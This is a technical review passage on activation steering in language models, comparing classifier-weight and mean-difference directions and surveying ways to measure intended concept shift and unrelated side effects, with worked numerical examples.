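Trained classifiers show the same relationship. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined 150 classifiers across 25 tasks, three layers and two language models. The median cosine similarity between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99. Between the weights and the pattern, it was only 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The gap can be smaller, as with the sentiment classifier of Tigges and colleagues, which pointed almost exactly along the mean difference.

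### Evidence for the mean difference, and a case against it

In image networks, researchers can insert a concept into a picture and measure how the activations change. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (*Navigating Neural Space*, 2022) did this with concepts such as a timestamp printed on photographs of skin lesions. They compared the measured change with the weights of a linear classifier and with the pattern, which for two classes is the mean difference. On three datasets, and in all 13 convolutional layers of one network, the classifier separated the examples better, but the mean difference was closer to the direction of the measured change.

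Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a theoretical argument for steering language models with the mean difference. Given pairs of hidden states, h₊ with the concept and h₋ without it, the single vector v that minimizes the average squared distance between h₋ + v and h₊ is the average of h₊ − h₋, which is the mean difference. In the ideal case, where every pair differs by the same vector, the mean difference equals that vector.

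However, the proof treats every difference between the paired states as part of the target. Suppose feature A is positive sentiment and feature B is text length, and that the positive training texts also happen to be longer:

Δμ = (1, 1) and Σ_W = [[1, 0], [0, 25]].

Length varies a lot within each class, so it is weak evidence of sentiment. The Fisher discriminant gives it almost no weight, with w ∝ (1, 0.04), and has an AUROC of about 0.76. The mean difference weights both features equally, and its AUROC is only about 0.61. Steering along the mean difference changes length as much as sentiment, so the classifier direction is more selective here. The unwanted change in length is still small relative to length's spread, because one unit is only a fifth of its standard deviation.

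Sampling error makes this problem worse. With 100 texts per class, the estimated difference in length has a standard error of about 0.7, compared with 0.14 for sentiment. A mean-difference vector would therefore often include a sizeable shift in length even if the true difference in length were zero.

Covariance adjustment reduces the influence of noisy confounds but amplifies consistent ones. The classifier gave length little weight only because length was noisy. If the variance of B were 0.04 instead of 25, the Fisher discriminant would be (1, 25) and the classifier would rely almost entirely on B. A classifier could likewise rely on a stock phrase that opens nearly every positive training text.

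### Correlates in the labels

Classifiers and mean differences both pick up whatever correlates with the labels. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained on data in which French text is disproportionately about men. Suppose 80% of the French texts and 50% of the English ones are about men, and that language and gender contribute separately to the hidden state. Then the mean difference, Δμ, equals the language difference plus 0.3 times the gender difference, so steering toward French also moves the text toward men. The hidden states and labels alone don't determine which part of Δμ is meant to be "French". Balancing the texts by gender would remove the gender part, but researchers can only balance for confounds they have thought of.

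### A family between the two directions

The two examples favor opposite directions, so it makes sense to look between them as well. Sadeghi and Becker use the family

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is zero or more. At λ = 0 this is the Fisher discriminant, provided Σ_W has an inverse. As λ grows, λI swamps the differences in Σ_W, and the direction approaches Δμ. For the two examples, the family looks like this:

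| λ | Direction when B tracks A's noise | AUROC | Direction when B is text length | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 0.88 | (1, 0.04) | 0.76 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.84 | (1, 0.08) | 0.76 |
| 9 | (1, −0.08) | 0.77 | (1, 0.29) | 0.70 |
| No limit | (1, 0) | 0.76 | (1, 1) | 0.61 |

Detection is best at λ = 0 in both cases, as it always is when Σ_W is known exactly. For steering, the bottom row is better when pushing B down would do harm, and the top row is better when B is an unwanted confound. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments with this family of directions, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection.

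The effect of λ depends on its size relative to the variance of the hidden states, so Sadeghi and Becker express it as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. At the layers they used, τ was about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model, so λ = 1 would give nearly the mean difference in Llama and almost full covariance adjustment in Gemma.

With fewer examples than dimensions, Σ_W has no inverse, so the formula fails at λ = 0. As λ shrinks toward zero, the direction approaches that of the part of Δμ orthogonal to all the variation within the classes. Every training example of a class gets the same score along this direction, but the scores of new examples vary.

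Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared length of the weights, gives exactly this family when the targets are the labels 0 and 1. Logistic regression also converges to Σ_W⁻¹Δμ when the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance and the data is unlimited. But with fewer examples than dimensions and almost no penalty, it approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Its weights also depend on how long training runs. If the weights and the constant start at zero and the classes are equal in size, the first gradient step points exactly along Δμ, because every predicted probability is still 0.5. Later steps can move the weights well away from that direction, as Im and Li note. Results for the formula may therefore not hold for a logistic classifier trained in the usual way.

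### What the later layers use

The formulas so far use only hidden states and labels, but the effect of steering also depends on the rest of the model. A small push δ changes an output quantity, such as the log-odds of positive words over negative ones, by approximately g·δ, where g is the gradient of that quantity with respect to the hidden state. Neither w nor Δμ has to point in the direction of g.

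In the earlier example, where B only tracks the noise in A, g is (1, 0) if the later layers respond to A alone. A push of length one then changes the output by 1 along Δμ and by 0.78 along w. But the later layers may have learned to cancel the noise, as the classifier does. In that case g is (1, −0.8), and the same push changes the output by 1 along Δμ and by 1.28 along w. This possibility is the best argument for steering with classifier weights, and the filter and pattern argument does not rule it out.

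Sadeghi and Becker tested the simple assumption that a push affects behaviour only through its component along Δμ. This assumption correctly predicted which part of the family would steer best for both concepts in all three of their models. But it underestimated how strongly the intermediate directions changed sentiment, so some of the component at right angles to Δμ must also have had an effect.

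A classifier can also find information that the later layers hardly use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how ordinary least squares, with no penalty, favors such information. They describe hidden states along their principal components, which are perpendicular axes on which the data are uncorrelated. The weight on each component is

cov/(σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the component's covariance with the target, σ² its variance, n the number of examples and λ the ridge penalty. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant component has some covariance with the target by chance. Without a penalty, dividing by a tiny σ² turns this into a large weight. With 8,000 examples and a target whose standard deviation is 1, an irrelevant component typically gets a weight of about 0.01 if σ is 1 and about 1.1 if σ is 0.01.

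They tested this on Llama-2-7B by predicting people's years of birth from the hidden state at the end of their names. To see whether the model used a direction, they replaced one person's value along it with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to match. Swaps along the unpenalized direction left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention, while swaps along the best ridge direction cut it to 7.1. A direction trained on the results of such swaps reached 6.4. The ridge direction was 26 degrees from this trained direction, compared with 85 degrees for the unpenalized one.

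In Llama, the unpenalized direction's prediction error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on held-out ones, which showed that it had overfit. A small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process was a harder case, because the unpenalized direction predicted the target far better than the ridge direction even on held-out sequences, yet steering with it had almost no effect.

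In both models, steering improved as the penalty increased, up to a point, and then got worse. In Llama, the ridge direction had little overlap with a component that had about 6,700 times its variance, so it was not simply the direction with the most variance. Emneby and colleagues kept the changes in both tests within the range that occurs naturally, so a much larger change along the unpenalized direction might still have an effect. Their theory covers regression on continuous targets, and they leave logistic classifiers to future work.

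*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) addresses the problem more directly. For each concept and layer, it finds the directions in the hidden state that most affect later computation, then trains a linear classifier that can use only those directions. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved substantially, especially in the early and middle layers. The unrestricted classifiers had evidently gained a little accuracy from directions of little use for steering.

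### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose a way to calculate the direction that changes a concept from the direction that reads it. They work at the last layer, where the logit of each token y is simply h·u_y, the dot product of the hidden state h and the token's output vector u_y. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore h·(u_queen − u_king). If the vector differences for "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man", and similar pairs all point the same way, that shared direction, r, reads the male–female concept from any hidden state.

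Changing the concept takes a displacement s that raises the score along r without affecting other concepts. The other concepts in question are those that can vary independently of the target, which Park and colleagues call causally separable. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The displacement has to satisfy

s·r > 0 and s·r′ = 0

for the reading direction r′ of every causally separable concept.

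For example, suppose the target concept's reading direction is r = (1, 0) and another concept's is r′ = (0.6, 0.8). A step of length one along r raises the target's log-odds by 1 but also raises the other concept's by 0.6. The step s = (0.8, −0.6), also of length one, raises the target's log-odds by 0.8 and leaves the other concept's unchanged. The reading direction and the direction that changes only the target are the same only if r is perpendicular to the reading direction of every concept that should stay fixed.

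Whether two reading directions are perpendicular depends on how one measures angles, and the model's predictions do not determine this. If A is any invertible matrix, replacing every u_y with Au_y and every h with (A⁻¹)ᵀh leaves all the logits unchanged but alters the angles between the output vectors. Park and colleagues therefore choose an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They call it a causal inner product and write it as rᵀMr′ = 0, where M is a symmetric matrix. If there are enough separable concepts to span the space, the displacement for each concept is

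s = Mr.

To estimate M, they assume that for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, its values on two separable concepts are uncorrelated. This narrows the choice of M but leaves as many free numbers as the hidden state has dimensions. They have no principle for setting these numbers, so they make the simplest choice, M = C⁻¹, where C is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary.

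Of the 27 concepts tested on Llama-2-7B, only the relation between a thing and its part seemed to have no shared direction. In contexts such as "Long live the", adding the male–female displacement raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" but did not change those of "King" over "king", as the theory predicts.

The blog post *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* questions what such results show. Multiplying by an inverse covariance spreads out the output vectors, and in thousands of dimensions most of them then end up nearly perpendicular anyway. The post found the same geometry for made-up categories of unrelated words and for random, untrained output vectors. Joy and sadness also came out nearly perpendicular, although opposites might be expected to point in opposite directions.

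This criticism also weakens the steering test. At the last layer, the change in the log-odds of "King" over "king" is the dot product of the displacement and u_King − u_king, so if C⁻¹ makes almost everything perpendicular, we should expect that change to be near zero. The method may still be useful for limiting side effects at that layer, but the test is weak evidence that the model organizes its concepts this way.

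Park and colleagues also leave the middle layers to future work. A hidden state in those layers passes through more nonlinear layers before it reaches the output vectors, so C⁻¹ gives no direct way to turn a middle-layer classifier into a steering vector.

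## How is the shift in the intended concept measured?

Researchers can't tell from the arguments about directions which one steers best for a given concept, so they have to try the candidates and measure how much each one shifts the intended concept. They can compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, or compare the responses it writes. Comparing probabilities takes less compute and reveals smaller changes, but readers see the responses.

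### The log-odds of concept words

The measure closest to the model uses two lists of words, such as positive and negative ones. For one prompt, let P₊ be the total probability of the positive words as the next token and P₋ the total for the negative words. The log-odds are

L = ln(P₊/P₋),

and the target shift is L with steering minus L without it, averaged over prompts. Sadeghi and Becker used the log-odds of positive versus negative words to measure sentiment, on reviews that they had not used to compute their directions. Truthfulness has no such word lists, so they took questions from TruthfulQA and measured how much steering widened the margin between the true answer and the best-scoring false one.

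Measuring the shift with word lists takes one pass through the model per prompt and no random sampling, so even a slight shift shows up. But L depends only on the ratio of P₊ to P₋. Suppose both start at 2%. If steering changes them to 4% and 1%, L rises by ln 4, or about 1.39. If it changes them to 0.04% and 0.01%, L rises by the same amount, although positive words have become 50 times rarer.

Equal changes in L can also correspond to very different changes in probability. A rise in L from −6 to −4 increases the positive words' share of the two lists' combined probability from 0.2% to 1.8%, while a rise from −1 to 1 increases it from 27% to 73%. The measure also misses anything that takes more than one word to express. If a review continues with "not bad at all", the next word is "not", which is on neither list.

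### Counterfactual pairs

A stricter choice of words matches each word with a counterpart that differs only in the concept. For the male–female concept, "father" goes with "mother", while "friend" belongs to no pair. In their 2026 paper on softmax, Park and colleagues calculate the probability of the concept as

P(concept) = Σ P(yᵢ¹) / [Σ P(yᵢ⁰) + Σ P(yᵢ¹)],

where yᵢ¹ is the word in pair i that has the concept and yᵢ⁰ is its counterpart.

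Suppose a model continues "He is my" with "father" at 0.4, "mother" at 0.1 and "friend" at 0.5. The probability of "female" is 0.1/(0.4 + 0.1), or 0.2. Ideal steering would move probability only from "father" to "mother". If it swapped their values and left "friend" at 0.5, the probability of "female" would rise to 0.8. But it would also be 0.8 if steering left "father" at 0.01 and "mother" at 0.04 and raised "friend" to 0.95.

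Park and colleagues saw this kind of leak in Gemma-3-4B. They steered a sentence ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and" toward third-person verbs, which should turn "maintain" into "maintains". As they added the classifier direction, a lot of probability also moved to the unrelated word "to". The concept's probability doesn't show this, so they measure off-target shift separately by tracking the total probability of the pairs.

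If the change in a concept's probability and the change in its log-odds, L, are computed from the same words, they rank two vectors the same way on any one prompt, because the probability is the logistic function of L. The rankings can differ when researchers average over prompts. If the concept's probability on one prompt rises from 0.98 to 0.998, that is a change of only 0.018 in probability but 2.3 in log-odds, so the prompt can have much more influence on the average change in log-odds. Suitable word pairs are easy to find for verb forms or for English and French words, but hard to find for concepts like anger or honesty.

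Another approach avoids choosing the words in advance. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They squared the change in probability of every term in a large vocabulary and added up the squares. The sum is about 1 if steering moves nearly all the probability to one term, and about 0.5 if it divides the probability equally between two. Joseph and colleagues point out that this measures only how concentrated the change is, so a direction that promotes both "carrot" and "organization" can score as well as one that promotes two related terms.

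### A separate text classifier

The remaining measures use generated text. If yᵢ is the unsteered response to prompt i, yᵢ′ the steered one and C a text classifier's probability that the concept is present, the target shift is

(1/n) Σ [C(yᵢ′) − C(yᵢ)].

This classifier takes words as input, not hidden states, so it is separate from the one that supplied the steering vector. It can detect a concept spread over a whole response, and it always gives the same answer for the same text.

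A text classifier can misclassify text unlike its training data, and strong steering produces a lot of such text, including single words repeated over and over. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers text toward the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of thinking skills from remembering to creating. The paper supplements its classifier results with scores from an LLM judge. It describes these scores as a stricter test because they are lower for responses that force in the concept at the expense of coherence.

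The classifier's label can also be narrower than the goal. For TruthfulQA, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses two fine-tuned models, one to judge whether an answer is true and one to judge whether it is informative. With only the truth judge, a vector that made the model evade every question could look successful.

### An LLM judge's concept score

An LLM judge can score concepts that have no trained classifier. Many recent papers use the 0-to-2 rubric from AXBENCH. In the wording of *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, 0 means that the concept is absent, 1 that it is present only minimally or awkwardly, and 2 that the text incorporates it fully and naturally. The prompt also includes an instruction to disregard grammar and logical coherence, but the top score requires natural use, so the concept score probably reflects some fluency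 as well.

When Wu and colleagues asked the judge for a single score covering both the concept and the instruction, the score usually did not reflect a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. They therefore ask for the concept score separately from the instruction and fluency scores, which help measure off-target shift.

The judge's instructions must also specify which text to score, because a concept already mentioned in the prompt may otherwise be counted as an effect of steering. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instructs its judge to rate only the continuation, and to accept a concept that the text expresses without naming it.

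The rubric rates one response at a time, so the target shift is the average rating of steered responses minus the average rating of unsteered ones. If steered responses average 1.4 and unsteered ones 0.9, the target shift is 0.5. An average doesn't show how the ratings are distributed, since a mean of 1 could come from responses that all barely mention the concept or from an even mix of 0s and 2s.

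A model steered toward "animals" could average a perfect score of 2 by mentioning only dogs, which would be a narrow effect. *MAxBench* (2026) therefore includes a diversity score, for which an LLM extracts every instance of the concept from the steered responses and, where possible, assigns each to a category.

The evidence that these scores match human judgment is limited but encouraging. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues had five people each rate 30 steered responses from Gemma-2-9B. The judge's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.58, and the human ratings correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but a correlation of 0.58 means that one set of ratings accounts for only about a third of the variance in the other. Averaging over many responses reduces random errors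 but not any consistent bias in the judge's scores.

### The semantic shift rate

A judge can also compare two responses directly. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) steered a model toward a trait, such as talking like a pirate, while it wrote sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model on those sequences to see whether it would pick up the trait. Their semantic shift rate is the share of the copy's completions that a judge finds to have moved toward the trait, compared with the original model's responses. The same calculation works for a steered model.

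For traits such as the pirate persona, the judge prompt covers vocabulary ("matey", "ahoy") and tone. A clear change in either counts as a yes, and weak evidence counts as a no. The rate of yes answers is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure how far each response moved, and responses that moved away from the trait count the same as those that didn't move. Two random samples from an unchanged model also differ, so researchers should measure how often the judge reports a shift between those. The prompt also labels which response came from the changed model, which may bias the judge toward a yes. Hiding the labels and shuffling the order would remove that cue.

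For favorite animals, Blank and colleagues counted how often the model named the target animal. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model named cats 18.2% of the time after training on another model's number sequences, compared with 17.7% before training, so there was little sign of transfer.

Counting words can also give a high score to steering that is too strong. When Blank and colleagues steered too hard toward an animal, the model named it even when asked for its least favorite animal. They therefore added questions for which the target animal would be the wrong answer. They reported the highest rate at which the model named the animal on ordinary questions, considering only steering that kept the rate on the added questions below 10%.

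A random vector is another useful comparison, because some behaviors change when almost any vector is added. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "I don't know" on factual questions. Among questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering raised the share it declined to answer by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Random vectors that disturbed neutral text as much as the steering vector did raised that share by only 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the shift came from the chosen direction.

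Another set contained questions that the models had first answered wrongly but then answered correctly in at least one of five further attempts. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these answers, while the random vectors corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so the corrections may not show that steering helped the models recall facts.

### Embedding shift

Embedding shift needs neither a word list nor a rubric. Researchers turn each response into a sentence embedding and subtract:

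dᵢ = e(yᵢ′) − e(yᵢ),

where e(y) is the embedding of response y. The vector dᵢ describes how steering moved the response to prompt i in the embedding model's space of meanings. They then calculate the cosine similarity for every pair of prompts and take the average:

consistency = [2/(n(n − 1))] Σ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j.

A value near 1 means that steering moved all the responses in nearly the same direction.

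For example, suppose three prompts give the shifts (0.3, 0.1), (0.25, −0.05) and (−0.1, 0.3). The cosine is 0.87 between the first two, 0 between the first and third, and −0.50 between the second and third. The consistency, which is the average of these cosines, is about 0.12 because the third response shifted in a different direction from the other two. Without that prompt, it would be 0.87.

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) used this measure to test whether a mean-difference vector mixes several concepts. They matched each hidden state from biomedical answers with a similar one from general answers, and did the same for unsafe and safe answers. They then subtracted the matched states and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few learned directions. It produced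 16 directions for each combination of dataset, model and layer, and LLM judges kept two to seven of them.

They then steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 128 general instructions at three strengths, and embedded the responses with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. On the biomedical data, the component directions at every strength gave more consistent shifts on average than the mean difference did. On the unsafe data, shifts from two different components were much less alike than shifts from the same component for one layer of Llama, so the components had distinct effects.

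Hiramatsu and colleagues also had an LLM judge name the main concept that steering had added to each response, and measured how similar these descriptions were. In seven of the eight combinations, the mean difference scored between 0.14 and 0.24, while the components averaged between 0.29 and 0.55. Some of this advantage came from the selection, because the judges had kept only components that reliably produced their described effect. When Hiramatsu and colleagues put randomly chosen differences through the same selection, those that passed scored higher than the mean difference in five of the seven combinations where any passed. The learned components still scored higher than the random ones in six of the seven.

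The eighth combination shows that consistency is not enough, because a vector can move responses consistently toward something other than the intended concept. On the unsafe data, at one layer of Qwen, the mean difference scored 0.50, above the components' average of 0.44. But the vector was narrowly about cyberattacks, although it was supposed to represent unsafe content in general.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A vector for biomedicine might produce one response about diabetes and another about clinical trials, as a vector for a broad concept should, but it would score lower than a vector that always produces responses about diabetes.

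Embedding shift can even score well when steering breaks the model. Suppose strong steering makes the model write the same nonsense, with embedding m, for every prompt. Each shift is then m minus the embedding of the original response. If all these embeddings have length one and are perpendicular to one another, the dot product of any two shifts is 1 and each shift has a squared length of 2, so their cosine, and hence the consistency, is 0.5. Cosines also don't depend on the size of a shift, so a barely noticeable change can score as well as a large one.

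Researchers need a reference direction to tell whether a shift moves toward the intended concept. They could embed human-written texts with and without the concept, subtract the average embedding of the texts without it from the average of the texts with it, and measure how far each shift goes in the resulting direction. If that direction is (1, 0) in the three-prompt example, the first two responses moved toward the concept by 0.3 and 0.25, and the third moved away from it by 0.1.

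### The circularity problem

A push along w raises the score of the classifier that supplied the steering vector for every hidden state, whatever the text means and whatever the later layers do. This would happen even if the classifier had been trained on random labels and detected nothing. A rise in that score therefore shows only that the software added the vector, so it can't be used to measure the target shift.

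A second classifier on the same layer may not solve the problem. If its weight vector is w₂ and the angle between w and w₂ is θ, the push raises its score by α‖w‖‖w₂‖cos θ. Zhao and colleagues found cosines of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between classifiers trained on different samples from the same pool of texts. A push along one classifier's weight vector would therefore raise another's score by roughly 80 to 90% of the most that any push of that length could. If both classifiers had learned to detect text length, both scores would still rise.

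Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, took more care with their validation classifiers. They used BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, on sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door", where the missing verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". They trained the intervening classifiers on 40% of the sentences and the validation classifiers on another 40%, and tested on the remaining 20%. In the validation data, they made the two nouns' grammatical numbers independent, so that a classifier couldn't infer whether "boy" was singular or plural from "keys".

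Their measure of target shift, called completeness, is

c = 1 − δ(p̂, p*),

where p̂ is the validation classifier's distribution after the intervention, p* is the intended distribution, and δ is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the intervention should change "singular" to "plural", p* puts all the probability on "plural", and c is simply the validation classifier's probability for "plural".

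In BERT's last layer, a linear method that moved hidden states to the other side of the classifiers' boundaries had a completeness of 1.00. Methods that tried to erase the noun's grammatical number scored about 0.3. More complete interventions generally did more damage to BERT's verb agreement, some evidence that the validation scores reflected information the model used. However, the validation classifiers were trained only on unaltered hidden states. Canby and colleagues think this may explain the low scores for erasure, since no English sentence has a subject without a number. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies similar checks to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its own intervention uses no classifier, so it cannot raise the validation score just by sharing a classifier's direction.

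The log-odds measure can be circular as well. If researchers build a last-layer steering vector from the difference between the output vectors of "queen" and "king" and then test it on the same two words, the log-odds are guaranteed to rise. They should test it on other pairs.

### What an independent check needs

A validation classifier for hidden states can show that the internal representation changed, but someone still has to examine the generated text. In Cheng and Amo Alonso's tests, every classifier score fell within the chosen range, yet some continuations were still toxic. An independent check therefore starts with steered and unsteered responses to the same new prompts.

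The validation classifier's training data should also come from a different source than the steering classifier's. Splitting one dataset in two protects against memorization but leaves the same confounds in both halves. If the positive texts are longer throughout the dataset, both classifiers can learn to detect length.

The scorer should be a group of people or a model separate from the one that wrote the training examples. In AXBENCH, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the positive training examples and judged the steered responses, so a vector could pick up that model's way of expressing a concept and earn a higher score for it. *Steerable by Design* (2026) separates the roles more carefully. It trains an attacking model to remove the steered concept, using rewards from a small local judge, and takes all its reported scores from a larger judge. The two judges are not fully independent, because the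 small one learned from the larger one's ratings and may make the same mistakes.

Human ratings don't depend on other language models, but they are scarce. Hiramatsu and colleagues used LLM judges to describe their directions, select them, and name the concepts in the steered responses. They acknowledge that they had no human annotations to check the descriptions against. Even a small sample of blind human ratings, with steered and unsteered responses in random order, would show whether readers notice the intended change.

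## How is change in unrelated content measured?

In this example, a model can continue a sentence with only five words, and a steering vector is meant to turn male words into female ones. The table gives each word's probability before steering, after steering that affects only the gendered words, and after steering that also affects unrelated words.

| Next word | Before | Clean push | Leaky push |
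|---|---|---|---|
| father | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| mother | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| uncle | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| aunt | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| friend | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Both pushes raise the female share of the four gendered words from 0.2 to 0.9, so the target shift is the same. But the leaky push also doubles the probability of "friend", a word unrelated to gender.

To measure the leak, add up the words that differ only in gender. "Father" and "mother" become "parent" with 0.50, "uncle" and "aunt" become "parent's sibling" with 0.20, and "friend" keeps its 0.30. The clean push leaves these three numbers unchanged, so the KL divergence is 0. The leaky push changes them to 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, which gives

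0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) ≈ 0.19 nats.

### Mass, KL divergence and rank

In their 2026 paper on softmax, Park and colleagues call this merged distribution the off-target distribution. Each matched pair becomes one item z, and every other word remains a separate item. The researchers compute three measures from the probabilities P₀(z) before steering and P(z) after it.

The simplest measure is the total probability mass on the matched pairs, which should stay constant. In the example, it stays at 0.70 after the clean push and falls to 0.40 after the leaky one. But the total also stays the same when probability moves from one pair to another. If steering swapped the probabilities of "parent" and "parent's sibling", the total would still be 0.70.

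The off-target KL divergence does register the swap, at about 0.27 nats. Its formula is

Σ P₀(z) ln[P₀(z)/P(z)].

The rank change is

Σ P₀(z) |1/r(z) − 1/r₀(z)|,

where r₀(z) and r(z) are the item's places in the order of probability before and after steering. The leaky push moves "friend" from second place to first and "parent" from first to second, for a rank change of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.40.

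Rank is worth measuring separately because the order of items can change even when the KL divergence is tiny. If three items start at 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 and the top two swap, the KL divergence is only 0.001 nats, but the rank change is 0.35. A model that always writes its most probable word would then write a different one. The KL divergence can also be large when the order stays the same. It is 0.52 nats if "parent" rises to 0.90 while "friend" falls to 0.07 and "parent's sibling" to 0.03. Park and colleagues found that adding a mean difference at the last layer kept the mass and the off-target KL nearly constant for several concepts, but could still reorder the other items considerably.

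An ordinary KL divergence over all five words mixes the two kinds of shift. It is 0.95 nats for the clean push and 1.14 for the leaky one, so even perfect steering looks like a large disturbance. Because the male–female ratio is the same in both pairs in this example, the ordinary KL is exactly the original mass on the pairs times the KL divergence of the concept (0.70 × 1.36 ≈ 0.95), plus the off-target KL (0 for the clean push and 0.19 for the leaky one).

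All three measures depend on the list of pairs. If the list omits "brother" and "sister", a correct change from one to the other counts as a leak.

### KL on neutral text as a side-effect budget

For concepts without suitable word pairs, researchers can measure the disturbance on text where the concept should play no role, so that any change counts as off-target. Sadeghi and Becker do this with 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. Their measure is

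K = (1/|N|) Σ KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p_T(·|x)),

where N is the set of sentences, and p₀ and p_T are the next-token distributions after sentence x without and with steering.

The order of the two distributions matters. With p₀ first, K is large when steering makes previously likely words improbable, and it is less sensitive to strange words becoming more likely. Suppose steering raises the probability of an absurd word from 0.1% to 10% and scales down everything else in proportion. The KL divergence is about 0.10 nats with p₀ first and 0.37 nats with p₀ second.

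Researchers can use K as a limit on side effects by adjusting each vector's strength until all the vectors produce the same K, then comparing the target shifts. Comparing at equal strength can favor the wrong vector. For small pushes, the target shift grows in proportion to the strength, while K grows with its square. Suppose that at α = 5, vector A raises the target's log-odds by 1.0 with K = 0.010, and vector B raises them by 0.8 with K = 0.0025. Doubling B's strength raises its K to 0.010 and its target shift to 1.6, so B produces the larger shift at equal K.

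Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, give the general rule. For a small push αv,

K ≈ ½α² vᵀFv and target shift ≈ α v·g,

where g is the gradient of the target score and F, the Fisher information, describes how quickly the next-token distribution changes along each direction. Solving the first expression for α and substituting it into the second gives

target shift ≈ √(2K) · v·g / √(vᵀFv).

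At a fixed K, only the last ratio differs between vectors. It is the target shift per unit of disturbance, and the length of v cancels out. Vectors of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv, so scaling them to the same length does not ensure that they cause the same disturbance.

Setting the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length doesn't solve this either. Sadeghi and Becker did so, and 0.1 suited their Llama and Qwen models but gave a side effect roughly 100 times too large in Gemma, so they used 0.01 there. They set the budget at the K that the mean difference produced at these strengths, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, which is a small disturbance. If a model gives each of two words a probability of 50%, a KL divergence of 0.002 nats corresponds to moving one of them to about 53%.

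In practice, no steering strength produces a K exactly equal to the budget, so they steer at six strengths and interpolate between the two results nearest the budget. Because K grows with the square of the strength, they interpolate in √K. For example, suppose K = 0.0004 gives a target shift of 0.2 and K = 0.0036 gives 0.6. A budget of 0.0016 has a √K of 0.04, halfway between 0.02 and 0.06, so the estimated shift is 0.4. The choice of budget could affect the ranking, so they repeat the comparison at budgets from a quarter of the original to four times the original.

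Luo and colleagues set each vector's strength using only the neutral prompts, before looking at any results on the target, so that nobody can tune the strength to make the vector's effect look good.

### Random directions as a control

A budget makes vectors comparable, but it doesn't show that the concept caused a target shift. Random directions at the same K show how much of the shift a disturbance of that size produces by itself, as with the "I don't know" answers in the previous section.

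Luo and colleagues studied this control in detail with a mean-difference vector for Qwen3-14B, meant to stop the model from going along with users' false beliefs. The vector raised their score by 4.23, and random directions at the same K raised it by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% as much. The right baseline for this score is therefore well above zero.

They also built two stricter kinds of comparison. The first used random directions drawn from the top eight principal components of the hidden states, where natural variation is largest. The second averaged the differences between paired positive and negative examples after reversing each difference with 50% probability.

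| 320 comparison directions of each kind | Standard deviation of cosine with the steering vector | 95th percentile of effect | Number that beat the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random within eight principal components | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 |
| Average of randomly reversed pairs | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 |

In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector. Outperforming random directions therefore shows only that the steering vector does better than directions unrelated to it. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the steering vector had 73% of its effect, so many different vectors would have passed the same test.

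The randomly reversed pairs have the opposite problem. They make a demanding comparison partly because the directions they produce can contain much of the steering vector being tested. A quarter of these directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector, and all four that beat it had cosines above 0.8. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing the cosines along with the result, which requires no extra model runs.

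The number of random directions matters too. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used only one, which lowered the rate of the target outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at strengths 16 and 32. The classifier-guided vectors still stood out at strength 32, with rates 34 points above and 25 points below the random direction's, but one draw can't show how widely random effects vary. Luo and colleagues used 320 draws because, with 100, even a vector that beats all of them has a p-value of at least 1/101, or about 0.03 after correction for three comparisons.

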